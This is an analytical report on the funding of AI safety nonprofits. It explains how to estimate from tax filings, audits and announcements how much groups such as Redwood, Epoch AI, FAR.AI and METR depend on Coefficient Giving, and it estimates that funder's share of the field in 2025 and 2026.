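US charities report their finances to the IRS on Form 990, which is public and includes schedules that give more detail. Private foundations such as Good Ventures file a different form.

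| Document | What an outsider can see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Form 990 | Total income, with government grants, fees and investment income shown separately | Which private donors gave, and how much |
| Schedule A | A five-year calculation of public support | The number and names of large donors |
| Schedule B | The size of large gifts, in some public copies | Donors' names and addresses |
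| Schedule I | Grants of more than $5,000 that the charity made to US organizations | The original donor, and the names of individual recipients |
| Form 990-PF | A private foundation's grants by recipient, both paid and approved for later, and its own large donors | Grants that the same donors made in other ways |

Form 990 gives the total income needed for a dependence ratio, and Schedule B can sometimes help identify how much of it came from Coefficient Giving. If the public copy of a Schedule B shows an unnamed gift of $2.4 million and Coefficient Giving's list has a grant of exactly that size in the same year, the two are probably the same grant. The match is harder to find if the grant arrived in instalments, or if the charity recorded a multi-year promise at its discounted value.

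Good Ventures' Form 990-PF is useful because it separates grants paid from grants promised, but it covers only part of the money the foundation's founders control. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly $10 billion more in Good Ventures and an unspecified amount in donor-advised funds. A grant from a donor-advised fund appears on the Schedule I of the charity that holds the account. That charity lists grants from all its accounts together, without identifying whose account each one came from.

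Public charities report foreign grants on Schedule F, which gives regions and amounts but not recipients' names. A grant from a donor-advised fund to a British think tank may therefore be impossible to identify from American filings. University research centres are also hard to study from tax returns, which cover the whole university.

A charity whose financial year ends in December has until 15 May to file its return, or until mid-November with an automatic extension. The IRS may then take months to publish it. Many returns for 2025 were therefore still being filed in November 2026, and income from a grant approved in August 2026 might not appear in a return until November 2027. Anyone can ask the charity for a copy, which it must provide, and this is sometimes faster than waiting for the IRS.

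### What Schedule A can prove

Schedule A can set an upper limit on how much a charity received from its largest private donor. In the most common version of the public support test, the charity adds up whatever each donor gave over five years beyond the 2% limit. Call that sum E, the charity's total support T and the largest donor's gifts G. The largest donor's excess can't be greater than the sum of all the excesses:

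G − 0.02T ≤ E, so G/T ≤ E/T + 0.02

For example, a charity with $20 million in total support and $9 million in excess gifts received at most $9.4 million, or 47%, from any one private donor. If only one donor exceeded the 2% threshold, that donor gave exactly 47%. If five did, they gave $11 million in total, and the largest donor might have given as little as $2.2 million, or 11%.

This limit can fail for Coefficient Giving because E generally excludes gifts from other public charities. If Coefficient Giving pays through its own public charity or a donor-advised fund, a group could depend on it entirely and still report no excess gifts on Schedule A. The exclusion for unusual grants can also leave out its grants. A low figure on Schedule A is therefore weak evidence that an organization doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving.

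### Audits, British accounts and organizations' own statements

An audited financial statement can be more helpful than a tax return, because US accounting standards require a note about any donor whose loss could soon do the organization severe harm. A typical note might give one donor's share of contributions, such as 62%, but usually not the donor's name. California, where many AI safety groups are based, requires charities with at least $2 million in annual revenue, excluding government grants, to have an audit and let the public see it.

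British charity accounts often name funders, especially for restricted grants, which a charity can spend only on a specified purpose, so the accounts can provide both parts of the dependence ratio. General support is harder to trace because the accounts may combine it with other donations in a single line. Charities in England and Wales have ten months to file, so accounts for a year ending in March 2026 may not appear until January 2027.

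Organizations' own announcements come out sooner than their tax returns, but they are selective. In 2025, FAR.AI announced over $30 million from several funders, and Open Philanthropy gave it a single grant of $28.7 million. If the announcement included that grant, one funder may have supplied nearly all the money. An organization could show how much it depends on each funder, without the wait for its tax return, by publishing its income by funder each year.

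### Which errors raise the ratio, and which lower it

Leaving out a Coefficient Giving grant makes an organization look less dependent on Coefficient Giving than it is. Leaving out another funder's grant makes it look more dependent if the analyst calculates total income by adding up published grants, but has no effect if the total comes from a tax return. Anonymous gifts also make an organization look more dependent when the total comes from published grants, because funders' lists don't include them. Some of these gifts may have come from donors whom Coefficient Giving advises.

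Double counting can raise or lower Open Philanthropy's apparent share of the field's funding. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant pays for FAR.AI's grants to other researchers. Suppose the field received $100 million, of which $60 million came from Open Philanthropy, including this grant. Open Philanthropy's share is 60%. If an analyst also counts FAR.AI's $12 million in grants as money from a separate funder, the total rises to $112 million and Open Philanthropy's share falls to 54%. If the analyst credits the second $12 million to Open Philanthropy instead, its share rises to 64%. Manifund's bulletin has some overlap of this kind, though Manifund doesn't expect it to change the overall picture much.

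The $12 million raises both FAR.AI's income and its dependence ratio, even though the money pays for other people's work. Losing it would end FAR.AI's grant programme but might not threaten its own researchers' salaries. It makes sense to calculate the ratio both with and without the money that an organization passes on to others.

Adding up the figures in SFF's tables can cause a different kind of double counting. In 2025 SFF recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which had already been awarded a faster "speculation grant" of $433,911. The two add up to about $723,000, but SFF's rule was to pay only the larger amount. In another round, SFF counted some money as recommended by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, although SFF or its sister company had already paid it. Adding the two programmes' lists would count that money twice.

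Spreading a multi-year grant over its term corrects the timing, but the amount counted can still be wrong. If Coefficient Giving later cancels the grant or the recipient fails to meet a condition, counting the full amount promised overstates dependence, even in an average over several years.

A total that includes gifts from the other donors Coefficient Giving advises overstates dependence on Good Ventures, but without those gifts it understates dependence on Coefficient Giving's recommendations. Moskovitz's gifts through SFF are similarly hard to classify, because they come from the same fortune as Good Ventures' money but are recommended by SFF's assessors. They should be listed separately, which is possible because SFF names the donor behind each grant.

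### How to reconstruct one organization's income

A careful analyst can combine these sources as follows.

1. Choose the financial year and the legal entities to include. Look for a fiscal sponsor or a sister organization. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a separate Action Fund that receives its own grants.
2. Take total income from the tax return or audited accounts, and separate private contributions from fees, government grants and investment income. For a sponsored project, ask for its own budget, because the sponsor's total is useless.
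3. Search every Coefficient Giving fund for the organization and its sponsor. Then check the funder's posts and the organization's announcements for missing grants.
4. Search other funders' lists, Trace, foundations' Forms 990-PF and charities' Schedules I. Record the original source of each entry, so that the same grant doesn't count twice.
5. Find out when each grant was paid and what period it covers. Use the same timing for grants and total income. If the tax return books grants at once but the analyst spreads them over several years, adjust the total as well.
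6. Separate direct grants, money from regrantors and gifts from advised donors. Exclude matching pledges unless the organization met the conditions.
7. Subtract all the identified income from the total. Give a range for the dependence ratio, because the remainder might include none of Coefficient Giving's money or consist entirely of it.

Suppose a charity has an income of $10 million, made up of $9 million in contributions and $1 million in fees, and all its grants cover a single year. Published records identify $4 million from Coefficient Giving and $3 million from other foundations. Some or all of the remaining $2 million in contributions could also have come from Coefficient Giving, so the dependence ratio is between 40% and 60%.

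Without an audit, the ratio could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An audit could narrow that range. If it shows that one donor supplied 55% of contributions, that donor gave $4.95 million. The donor must be Coefficient Giving, because none of the other six foundations could have given more than $3 million, even if all the unexplained money was theirs, and an unknown donor could have given at most $2 million. The ratio would then be 49.5%.

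## What share of AI safety funding comes from Coefficient Giving?

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. Its share will probably fall to between 50% and 65% in 2026, because several other funders plan to grow even faster than it does. Both figures leave out what AI companies and governments spend on safety. Including that spending could bring the 2026 share down to about a third, but nobody publishes reliable totals for it.

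### Earlier estimates

In July 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum added up what four funders had given to AI safety in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave $73 million, the FTX Future Fund about $32 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million. Open Philanthropy gave 62% of the $117 million total.

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, operated from February 2022 until FTX went bankrupt that November. The contributor counted only the fund's grants up to August, because recipients had to return many of the later ones, and thought the resulting $32 million might still be too high. Excluding the fund's grants, Open Philanthropy's share would be 86%.

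The contributor also estimated the cost of safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Conjecture. The contributor guessed the size of each team, multiplied it by a typical salary and roughly doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. This gave a total of about $32 million a year, and including it lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 49%. The estimate ranged from $19 million to $54 million, so the share could have been from 43% to 54%.

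A January 2025 update added figures for 2023. Open Philanthropy's giving had fallen to $46 million and SFF's had risen to about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave roughly $4 million, and Open Philanthropy's share was 57%. Part of the fall may be due to timing, since Open Philanthropy often made large multi-year grants. In 2021, for example, it gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

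The broader total for 2023 also included about $45 million from company teams, academic funders and individual donors, which reduces Coefficient Giving's share to 37%. That total leaves out the British government, which announced £100 million that year for a taskforce on advanced AI models, more than the three philanthropic funders gave together.

In December 2024, just after helping assess applications for SFF, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures. He also guessed that groups Good Ventures had stopped funding, such as many Republican-leaning think tanks, could get only about 25% of the available philanthropic money, which would mean Good Ventures controlled the other 75%.

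### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

The most complete recent figures are in the November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin. It includes three funders that started or changed form in 2026:

- Lightcone Commons runs grant rounds in which part-time evaluators advise several donors.
- The GTR AI Safety Fund is the grant programme of a Berlin foundation co-founded by the technology investor Jan Beckers.
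- The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in old hiring materials |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit of its plans |
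| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Target in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
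| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10M | €50M promised over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Mainly money left by the fund it replaced |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** | |

The estimate of the 2025 share is fairly reliable. The main gap in the data is Astralis, which gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months but published no annual totals. If it gave $30 million of that in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share was 69%. Also counting the $7.1 million that the Future of Life Institute gave in 2025, which Manifund left out of the table, lowers the share to 68%. The share could also be higher than estimated, because Coefficient Giving's public lists are incomplete. If they omit about $27 million, the difference between its own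 total and its main AI fund's list, the share was 74%.

The 2026 figure is much less certain. Coefficient Giving expects to give about two and a half times as much as in 2025, but the other funders' combined total would rise more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million. Much of that increase is based on targets and guesses. If the other twelve funders gave only half of what the table shows, Coefficient Giving's share would be 70%, about the same as in 2025.

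A shortfall that large is unlikely. SFF has already published its main recommendations, Astralis had raised more than $60 million by August, and Lightcone Commons appears to have decided its first round. Longview could exceed its $200 million target. Using Manifund's July estimate of $350 million for Longview would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 50%.

The largest uncertainty is the OpenAI Foundation, which has not yet published its AI grants. Manifund's estimate of $250 million is based partly on a June statement that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants. The programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so some of the money may go to work that few people would call AI safety. Coefficient Giving's share of the field is 58% if only $130 million of the foundation's money counts as AI safety funding, and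 62% if none does.

Double counting between the rows has little effect on the 54% figure. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Removing BlueDot's entire row and the known overlaps between the others raises the figure by half a percentage point.

### What the $1 billion covers

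Coefficient Giving has been inconsistent about whether its $1 billion forecast for 2026 includes biosecurity. In May, its employee Luke Muehlhauser wrote that it expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures "in AI grantmaking". But on a recruitment page, Coefficient Giving gives about the same amount as the expected total for AI and biosecurity together. In its profile, Manifund also says the $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, although in the table it compares the figure with other funders' spending on AI safety.

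If the $1 billion includes biosecurity, the AI part is at most $850 million, because Coefficient Giving said in September that it had given $150 million to biosecurity so far in 2026. Its share of the field would then fall from 54% to at most 50%.

The September post supports the AI-only reading. Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote there that the organization was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, compared with $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024. She listed biosecurity separately. Her 2026 figure is better to use than Muehlhauser's because it is more recent and she specified what it covers.

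It is also plausible given the organization's total giving, which Smith reported was on track to reach $2 billion in 2026. That would leave up to $850 million for fields other than AI and biosecurity, compared with roughly $600 million in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's forecasts of its AI giving can change within months. In March, Berger wrote in its annual letter that this giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might work on creating new organizations that would grow later. By September, Coefficient Giving expected to almost triple its AI giving.

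Muehlhauser's $1 billion also excludes gifts from the dozens of other donors who take Coefficient Giving's advice, and Manifund's table has no row for them. If those donors gave another $100 million directly to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share would rise to 56% counting all money that depends on its recommendations, or fall to 51% counting only money from Good Ventures.

### Counting only AI grants

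Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving falls from $409 million to $324 million without the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which also pays for work on risks other than AI. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million is closer to the right total, though it leaves out AI policy.

Other funders also support work outside AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that about $29 million of the $34.33 million in SFF's 2025 round went to AI, and most of the rest went to biosecurity and smaller causes. Macroscopic's planned $100 million for 2026 covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare. Longview's $60 million seems to be for AI alone, since Longview puts its total 2025 giving at more than $75 million.

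If SFF gave $29 million, Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 is 68% if its AI giving was $324 million and 70% if it was $351 million. Counting only AI grants makes little difference because it reduces both Coefficient Giving's amount and the total. Including Astralis would have a larger effect if it gave $30 million that year, lowering the 68% figure to 64%.

Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical AI safety research in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. There is no good way to calculate its share of funding for technical research alone, because most of the other large funders don't publish a similar breakdown.

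### Grants promised and grants paid

Coefficient Giving's forecast covers commitments, and many of its largest 2026 grants last more than one year. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of Epoch AI's three-year, $68 million grant.

Counting only one year of Epoch's grant and one year of Redwood Research's two-year, $70 million grant would lower the 2026 total by about $80 million and make Coefficient Giving's share 52%. Leaving out the conditional $52 million of Resolution's grant would reduce the share to just over 50%.

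This adjustment is incomplete because organizations are also spending grants that Coefficient Giving promised in earlier years, such as the three-year awards to BlueDot and FAR.AI in 2025. Some grants from other funders will also last several years. But a funder whose commitments are growing quickly will usually promise much more in a year than its grantees spend from its money. Coefficient Giving's share of what organizations spend in 2026 is therefore probably a little lower than its share of new grants.

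### Moskovitz's money in other funds

The 54% also leaves out money that Moskovitz gives through other funds, including his $29.03 million in SFF's 2026 round. That contribution accounts for almost all of SFF's growth since 2025.

Moskovitz also planned to give Lightcone Commons about $5 million for its first round. Adding both amounts to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion raises the share for 2026 from 54% to 56%. The total for the field doesn't change, because the SFF and Lightcone rows already include this money.

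The Lightcone figure could be too low. The amounts in its launch announcement add up to about $24 million, but by November Lightcone expected the round to total about $45 million, and its website no longer gave Moskovitz's contribution. Even if Moskovitz supplied the entire difference, the share would rise only to 57%. Tallinn's contributions to the two funds total about $44 million, or 2% of the field's total.

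Treating Moskovitz and Tuna as one patron could make a bigger difference in 2025, this time by lowering the share. If outside donors had supplied a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI grants, the same fraction they supplied of its giving across all fields, the couple's share of AI safety funding would have been 58% instead of 72%. But much of the outside money went to global health, so the true figure is probably closer to 72%.

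A group that Coefficient Giving's staff have turned down may still get Moskovitz's money through SFF. But if he stopped giving to AI safety, both sources would disappear.

### Company and government spending

Philanthropy pays for only part of the world's AI safety work. AI companies employ safety researchers, and governments run their own institutes and fund universities. Coefficient Giving's 2026 share of all AI safety funding would fall below half if companies and governments together spent more than about $150 million, and below a third if they spent more than about $1.15 billion.

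AI companies almost certainly spend more than $150 million a year on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people at AI companies, they would cost $150 million a year at $500,000 each, about what the 2023 estimate assumed for salary and other costs.

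Their real cost is probably higher. Berger wrote in March 2026 that people doing safety work at the biggest AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. At $3 million each, the 300 would cost $900 million, and Coefficient Giving's share would be 36%. Both totals include only a modest allowance for the computing power they use in experiments.

Companies' publications can't show what share of AI safety funding comes from Coefficient Giving. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 analysis, measured how much of several companies' published research was about safety, but warned that this had a doubtful connection to what it was trying to measure. A company may spend heavily on safety work that it never publishes, or publish safety papers that cost little to produce.

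In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA publicly promised computing power worth $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a pooled fund of over £27 million, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund have also contributed, so adding the whole pool to Manifund's table would count some money twice.

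It is also unclear how much of the companies' safety spending is comparable to a grant. A team that stops a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon reduces a serious risk, but it also makes the product easier to sell. Very little of this spending is available to an independent nonprofit that loses a grant. An estimate of Coefficient Giving's share that counts company spending helps describe who pays for AI safety work, but it is a poor guide to whether a nonprofit could replace Coefficient Giving's funding.

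### The comparison with climate philanthropy

Coefficient Giving's own estimate of philanthropic funding for AI safety is hard to reconcile with these figures. In October 2025, it said that philanthropic funding to limit climate change was about $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies they gave about $450–750 million to AI safety that year.

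Published figures for 2024 add up to much less, even with generous assumptions:

| Source of money | AI safety funding in 2024 | How the figure was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical work, security and field-building | $168M | Its own total |
| Coefficient Giving: policy and related work | $28M | Assumes the same proportion as in 2025 |
| SFF | $41M | Its total for all causes |
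| Longview Philanthropy | $30M | Upper limit, since its 2025 figure was more than double |
| Macroscopic | $30M | Assumes the same amount as in 2025 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $7M | Manifund's all-time estimate, less 2025 and 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $6M | Top of its usual annual range |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | $5M | Assumes half of its $10M |
| **Total** | **$315M** | |

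The total is $135 million below the low end of the range implied by Coefficient Giving's statement and less than half the high end. Climate philanthropy would be roughly 29 to 48 times as large as the total, rather than 20 times.

Some of the gap may come from unpublished gifts by wealthy people whom Coefficient Giving or Longview advised. Coefficient Giving may also have spent more on AI policy than the $28 million in the table. Or it may have used a broader definition of AI safety that includes work some foundations pay for on discrimination, privacy or AI's effects on democracy. Coefficient Giving didn't publish its calculation, so it is impossible to tell which of these it included.

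The implied total also makes Coefficient Giving's share look surprisingly small. The $196 million it gave would be 44% of the total if the field received $450 million, and 26% if the field received $750 million. Yet in the same article, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures were a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and Todd put Good Ventures alone at more than half.

The published figures give a share of 62%, which fits those descriptions better. The ratio of 20 was probably a rough illustration of how much more money goes to climate, not a careful measurement of AI safety funding, so it shouldn't be used to calculate the denominator for Coefficient Giving's share.

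### A range for each definition

The ranges below allow for the main gaps and conflicts in the figures. The 2026 ranges also depend on the large funders giving roughly what they plan to.

| What counts | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's share of all grants by the main funders | 68–74% | 50–65% |
| Its share of grants for AI only | 64–73% | 50–63% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the main funders' grants | 58–72% | 52–66% |
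| Coefficient Giving's share when company and government spending counts too | 28–57% | 34–50% |

The first three rows are similar because Coefficient Giving is so much larger than any other philanthropic funder. Moving $30 million from one category to another hardly affects a total of more than $1 billion. The last row is much less reliable because it is mostly based on the guess that there are 300 company staff. Heavy spending on computing power could also put the true share below the range.

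The first row is the most useful for judging how much nonprofits depend on Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the funding in 2025, so at least $250 million of the $566 million must have gone to organizations that got more than half of their grant money from Coefficient Giving. For 2026, its share is 54% and the minimum is about $150 million of $1.85 billion. The actual 2026 amount is higher, because Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, which started with no other funder, is $160 million.

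## How dependent are technical research organizations?

Coefficient Giving probably supplied more than 80% of the money that four technical AI safety groups recently raised: Resolution, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and Epoch AI. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether companies could lose control of their AI agents, doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its funders. The figures are less conclusive for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety.

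| Group | Latest income or budget | Known money from Coefficient Giving | Other named funders | Dependence ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108M, plus up to $52M | All of it | None at the start | 100% | Strong |
| Redwood Research | More than $35M a year from its newest grant | More than $70M over two years | None with a known amount | Probably above 80% | Moderate |
| FAR.AI | Over $30M promised in 2025 | $28.7M over three years | Schmidt Sciences, SFF, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, AI Safety Fund | About 82–96% of 2025 promises | Moderate |
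| Epoch AI | $26.7M in large gifts in 2026 | $26.1M in 2026 | SFF, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Sentinel Bio, individuals | At most 98% in 2026 and 86% in 2025 | Strong for gifts, weak for fees |
| METR | $13.6M income in 2024 | None named | Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, Longview, SFF and many others | Probably close to 0% | Moderate |
| MIRI | $8M expected budget for 2026 | $15.9M over its whole history | Moskovitz personally, Vitalik Buterin, SFF | No current ratio | Moderate |
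| Apollo Research | About $20M from investors in 2026 (estimate) | Part of about $2M in early grants | SFF, Manifund regrantors, GTR Foundation | No ratio | Weak |
| Center for AI Safety | Not established | Not established | SFF | No ratio | Weak |

The ratios cover different periods because some groups announce their grants, some list gifts by date and others publish little beyond a tax return.

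### Resolution

Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), it started in June 2026 and announced its grant in early July. Berger called the grant Coefficient Giving's biggest yet for technical AI safety. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving, so the talks probably began around when Resolution was founded, or earlier.

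Resolution will spend most of the money on people and computing. It wants large teams of theorists and engineers, with AI models doing part of the mathematical work. So it must buy tokens, the units of text AI companies charge by, as well as chip time for small and medium-sized experiments. It doesn't plan any large training runs.

The hiring and computing conditions on $52 million of Resolution's grant are less risky than the conditions on an SFF matching pledge. If Resolution hires slowly, it gets less money but also has fewer salaries to pay, whereas a group that fails to find matching donors still has the same expenses.

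Resolution plans to seek large sums from a mix of donors once it has shown that its approach works. To reduce Coefficient Giving's share to half, it would need another $160 million from other donors, for a total of $320 million. That $160 million is about two and a half times what SFF recommended for all 115 grants in its 2026 main round. Resolution thinks the OpenAI Foundation and the new wealth from Anthropic's stock market listing could greatly increase the donations available.

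Resolution also absorbed Timaeus, the group that Manifund's regrantors helped start in 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a later grant of $1.557 million for Timaeus's operating expenses. The merger therefore moved a group started with other donors' money into an organization with one funder. Manifund counts this as a success for its regrantors and calculates that if their grants had been an investment, they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its entire regranting budget to date.

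Resolution's base grant includes a small budget for supporting other alignment researchers and shared services. For recipients, all of that money counts as indirect exposure to Coefficient Giving.

### METR

METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that the conference organization TED brings together. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, the donors provided about $38 million in 2024 for Canary, METR's joint project with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million. The Audacious Project's backers include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. None of them appears among the main AI safety funders.

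METR now lists a wide range of supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation, Astralis, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from Longview's pooled funds and from grants that SFF recommends. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

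METR gives no amounts for these donors, so their relative importance is unknown. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which is based on tax returns, puts METR's 2024 income at $13.6 million, almost all of it contributions. That is less than the $17 million from the Audacious Project alone, so at least $3.4 million of the Audacious Project's money must have been received or recorded in another year.

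Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a database for grant seekers, lists three grants to METR in 2024, from the Alignment Research Center, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The largest was just over $4.5 million, or about a third of METR's income, and the median was $184,000, so the three totaled at most about $5 million. That leaves more than $8 million in contributions from other sources.

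These records don't rule out that METR received money from Moskovitz and Tuna. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages donor-advised funds, and the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, could have passed on another donor's gift. Moskovitz's money could also have reached METR through SFF's 2026 round. Still, it would be odd for METR to leave out Coefficient Giving if it were a major supporter, because METR thanks many much smaller ones by name.

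### METR's rules on company money

METR investigates incidents at AI companies and judges the companies' claims about the safety of their models. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess.

METR's *Why donate?* says the organization also can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The ban on directed gifts covers those an employee recommends through a donor-advised fund or asks someone else to make.

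*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* described a looser policy in 2025. METR, which Barnes founded, was then open to donations from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. Based on METR's 2024 income, that limit would have allowed almost $6.8 million a year. METR has since ruled out these donations, just as Anthropic's stock market listing gives many employees more money to donate.

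METR accepts what it describes as a significant amount of free tokens from AI companies, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. A dependence ratio leaves this support out, but if the companies began charging, METR would have to spend more on its research or do less of it.

Other technical groups have different rules. FAR.AI has received money from the AI Safety Fund, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Epoch AI does paid work for several companies. METR's published rule doesn't mention the OpenAI Foundation, but the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a gift from it would raise much the same concern as one from OpenAI.

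### Redwood Research

Redwood's tax returns, which ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* reproduces, show how misleading a single year can be.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9M | $2.3M | $11.6M |
| 2022 | $12.0M | $12.8M | $10.9M |
| 2023 | $10.0M | $12.6M | $8.3M |
| 2024 | $0.02M | $2.9M | $6.5M |

In 2024 Redwood received only $9,659 in contributions and funded its work almost entirely with money from earlier years. Coefficient Giving's share of contributions that year would therefore not show how much of the research it funded.

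Open Philanthropy recommended four early general support grants to Redwood, worth $9.42 million in total. If Redwood counted all four as 2021 income, they made up 68% of its income that year. The 2022 and 2023 figures are less useful for judging how dependent the research lab was. Redwood was also running Constellation, a shared workspace, in 2022, so some of its income and spending in those years was probably unrelated to its own research.

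Coefficient Giving's newest grant to Redwood is more than $70 million over two years, about 12 times as much per year as Redwood spent in 2024. Other sources would have to provide more than $17.5 million over the two years to bring Coefficient Giving's share below 80%. To supply that much, SFF would have to give Redwood more than a quarter of a round as large as its 2026 main round. Redwood's dependence ratio is therefore probably above 80%.

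### Epoch AI

Of the eight groups, Epoch AI publishes the most detailed donor list, *Our funding*, which gives dates and amounts for most gifts of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026. The other gifts with listed amounts came to $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving provided 96% of the listed total.

Epoch's list agrees well with Coefficient Giving's own account. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said its new $68 million grant was more than double its support over the previous four years. Epoch lists $25.1 million from Coefficient Giving before October, so the new grant is 2.7 times as large.

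Coefficient Giving's share of the listed gifts to Epoch was 86% in 2025 and 98% in 2026. Epoch had more large donors in 2025, including Tallinn, who gave $600,000, and Likith Govindaiah, who gave $400,000. In 2026 the only other listed donor was SFF, which made two grants totaling $646,000.

The true ratios are lower because Epoch also earns money from research contracts. Its clients have included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the UK government and the hedge fund Bridgewater, but Epoch doesn't publish what they paid. In 2025, about $760,000 in fees would have lowered Coefficient Giving's share from 86% to 80%, and $7.2 million would have lowered it to 50%. Lowering the 2026 share to 80% would take about $5.9 million in fees.

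Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, along with other assets. These investments could support it if AI companies continue to grow, but a fall in AI shares could reduce both its savings and its donors' wealth.

### FAR.AI

FAR.AI does technical research and runs events and grant programmes. It describes its funding as diversified. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports "over $30 million" for 2025. However, if that total includes Open Philanthropy's $28.7 million grant and was between $30 million and $35 million, Open Philanthropy supplied between 82% and 96% of it.

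FAR.AI's annual dependence may be lower. If we count only one year of the three-year grant and assume that all the other funders' money was for a single year, Coefficient Giving's share for that year would be between 60% and 88%. But some of the other money may come indirectly from Coefficient Giving, which supports one of the other funders, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Excluding the $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI to distribute to other researchers makes little difference to Open Philanthropy's share of FAR.AI's funding. If the larger grant included that money and FAR.AI raised exactly $30 million, the share would still be 93% without it.

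### MIRI, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety

MIRI works on the dangers of AI that is smarter than people. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, $5.4 million from Vitalik Buterin (a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum), and $3.4 million from SFF. These are lifetime totals, so they don't show how much MIRI depends on Coefficient Giving now.

MIRI received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and then held no fundraisers until December 2025. MIRI (2025) said it would end that year with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing more, and it projected a median budget of $8 million for 2026. Meeting the fundraiser's $6 million target would have given it $16 million, or two years of spending at that rate.

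MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. Moskovitz then gave $10 million, nearly three times as much, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI also announced a second large gift, possibly from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who gave at least $500,000 in 2026, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

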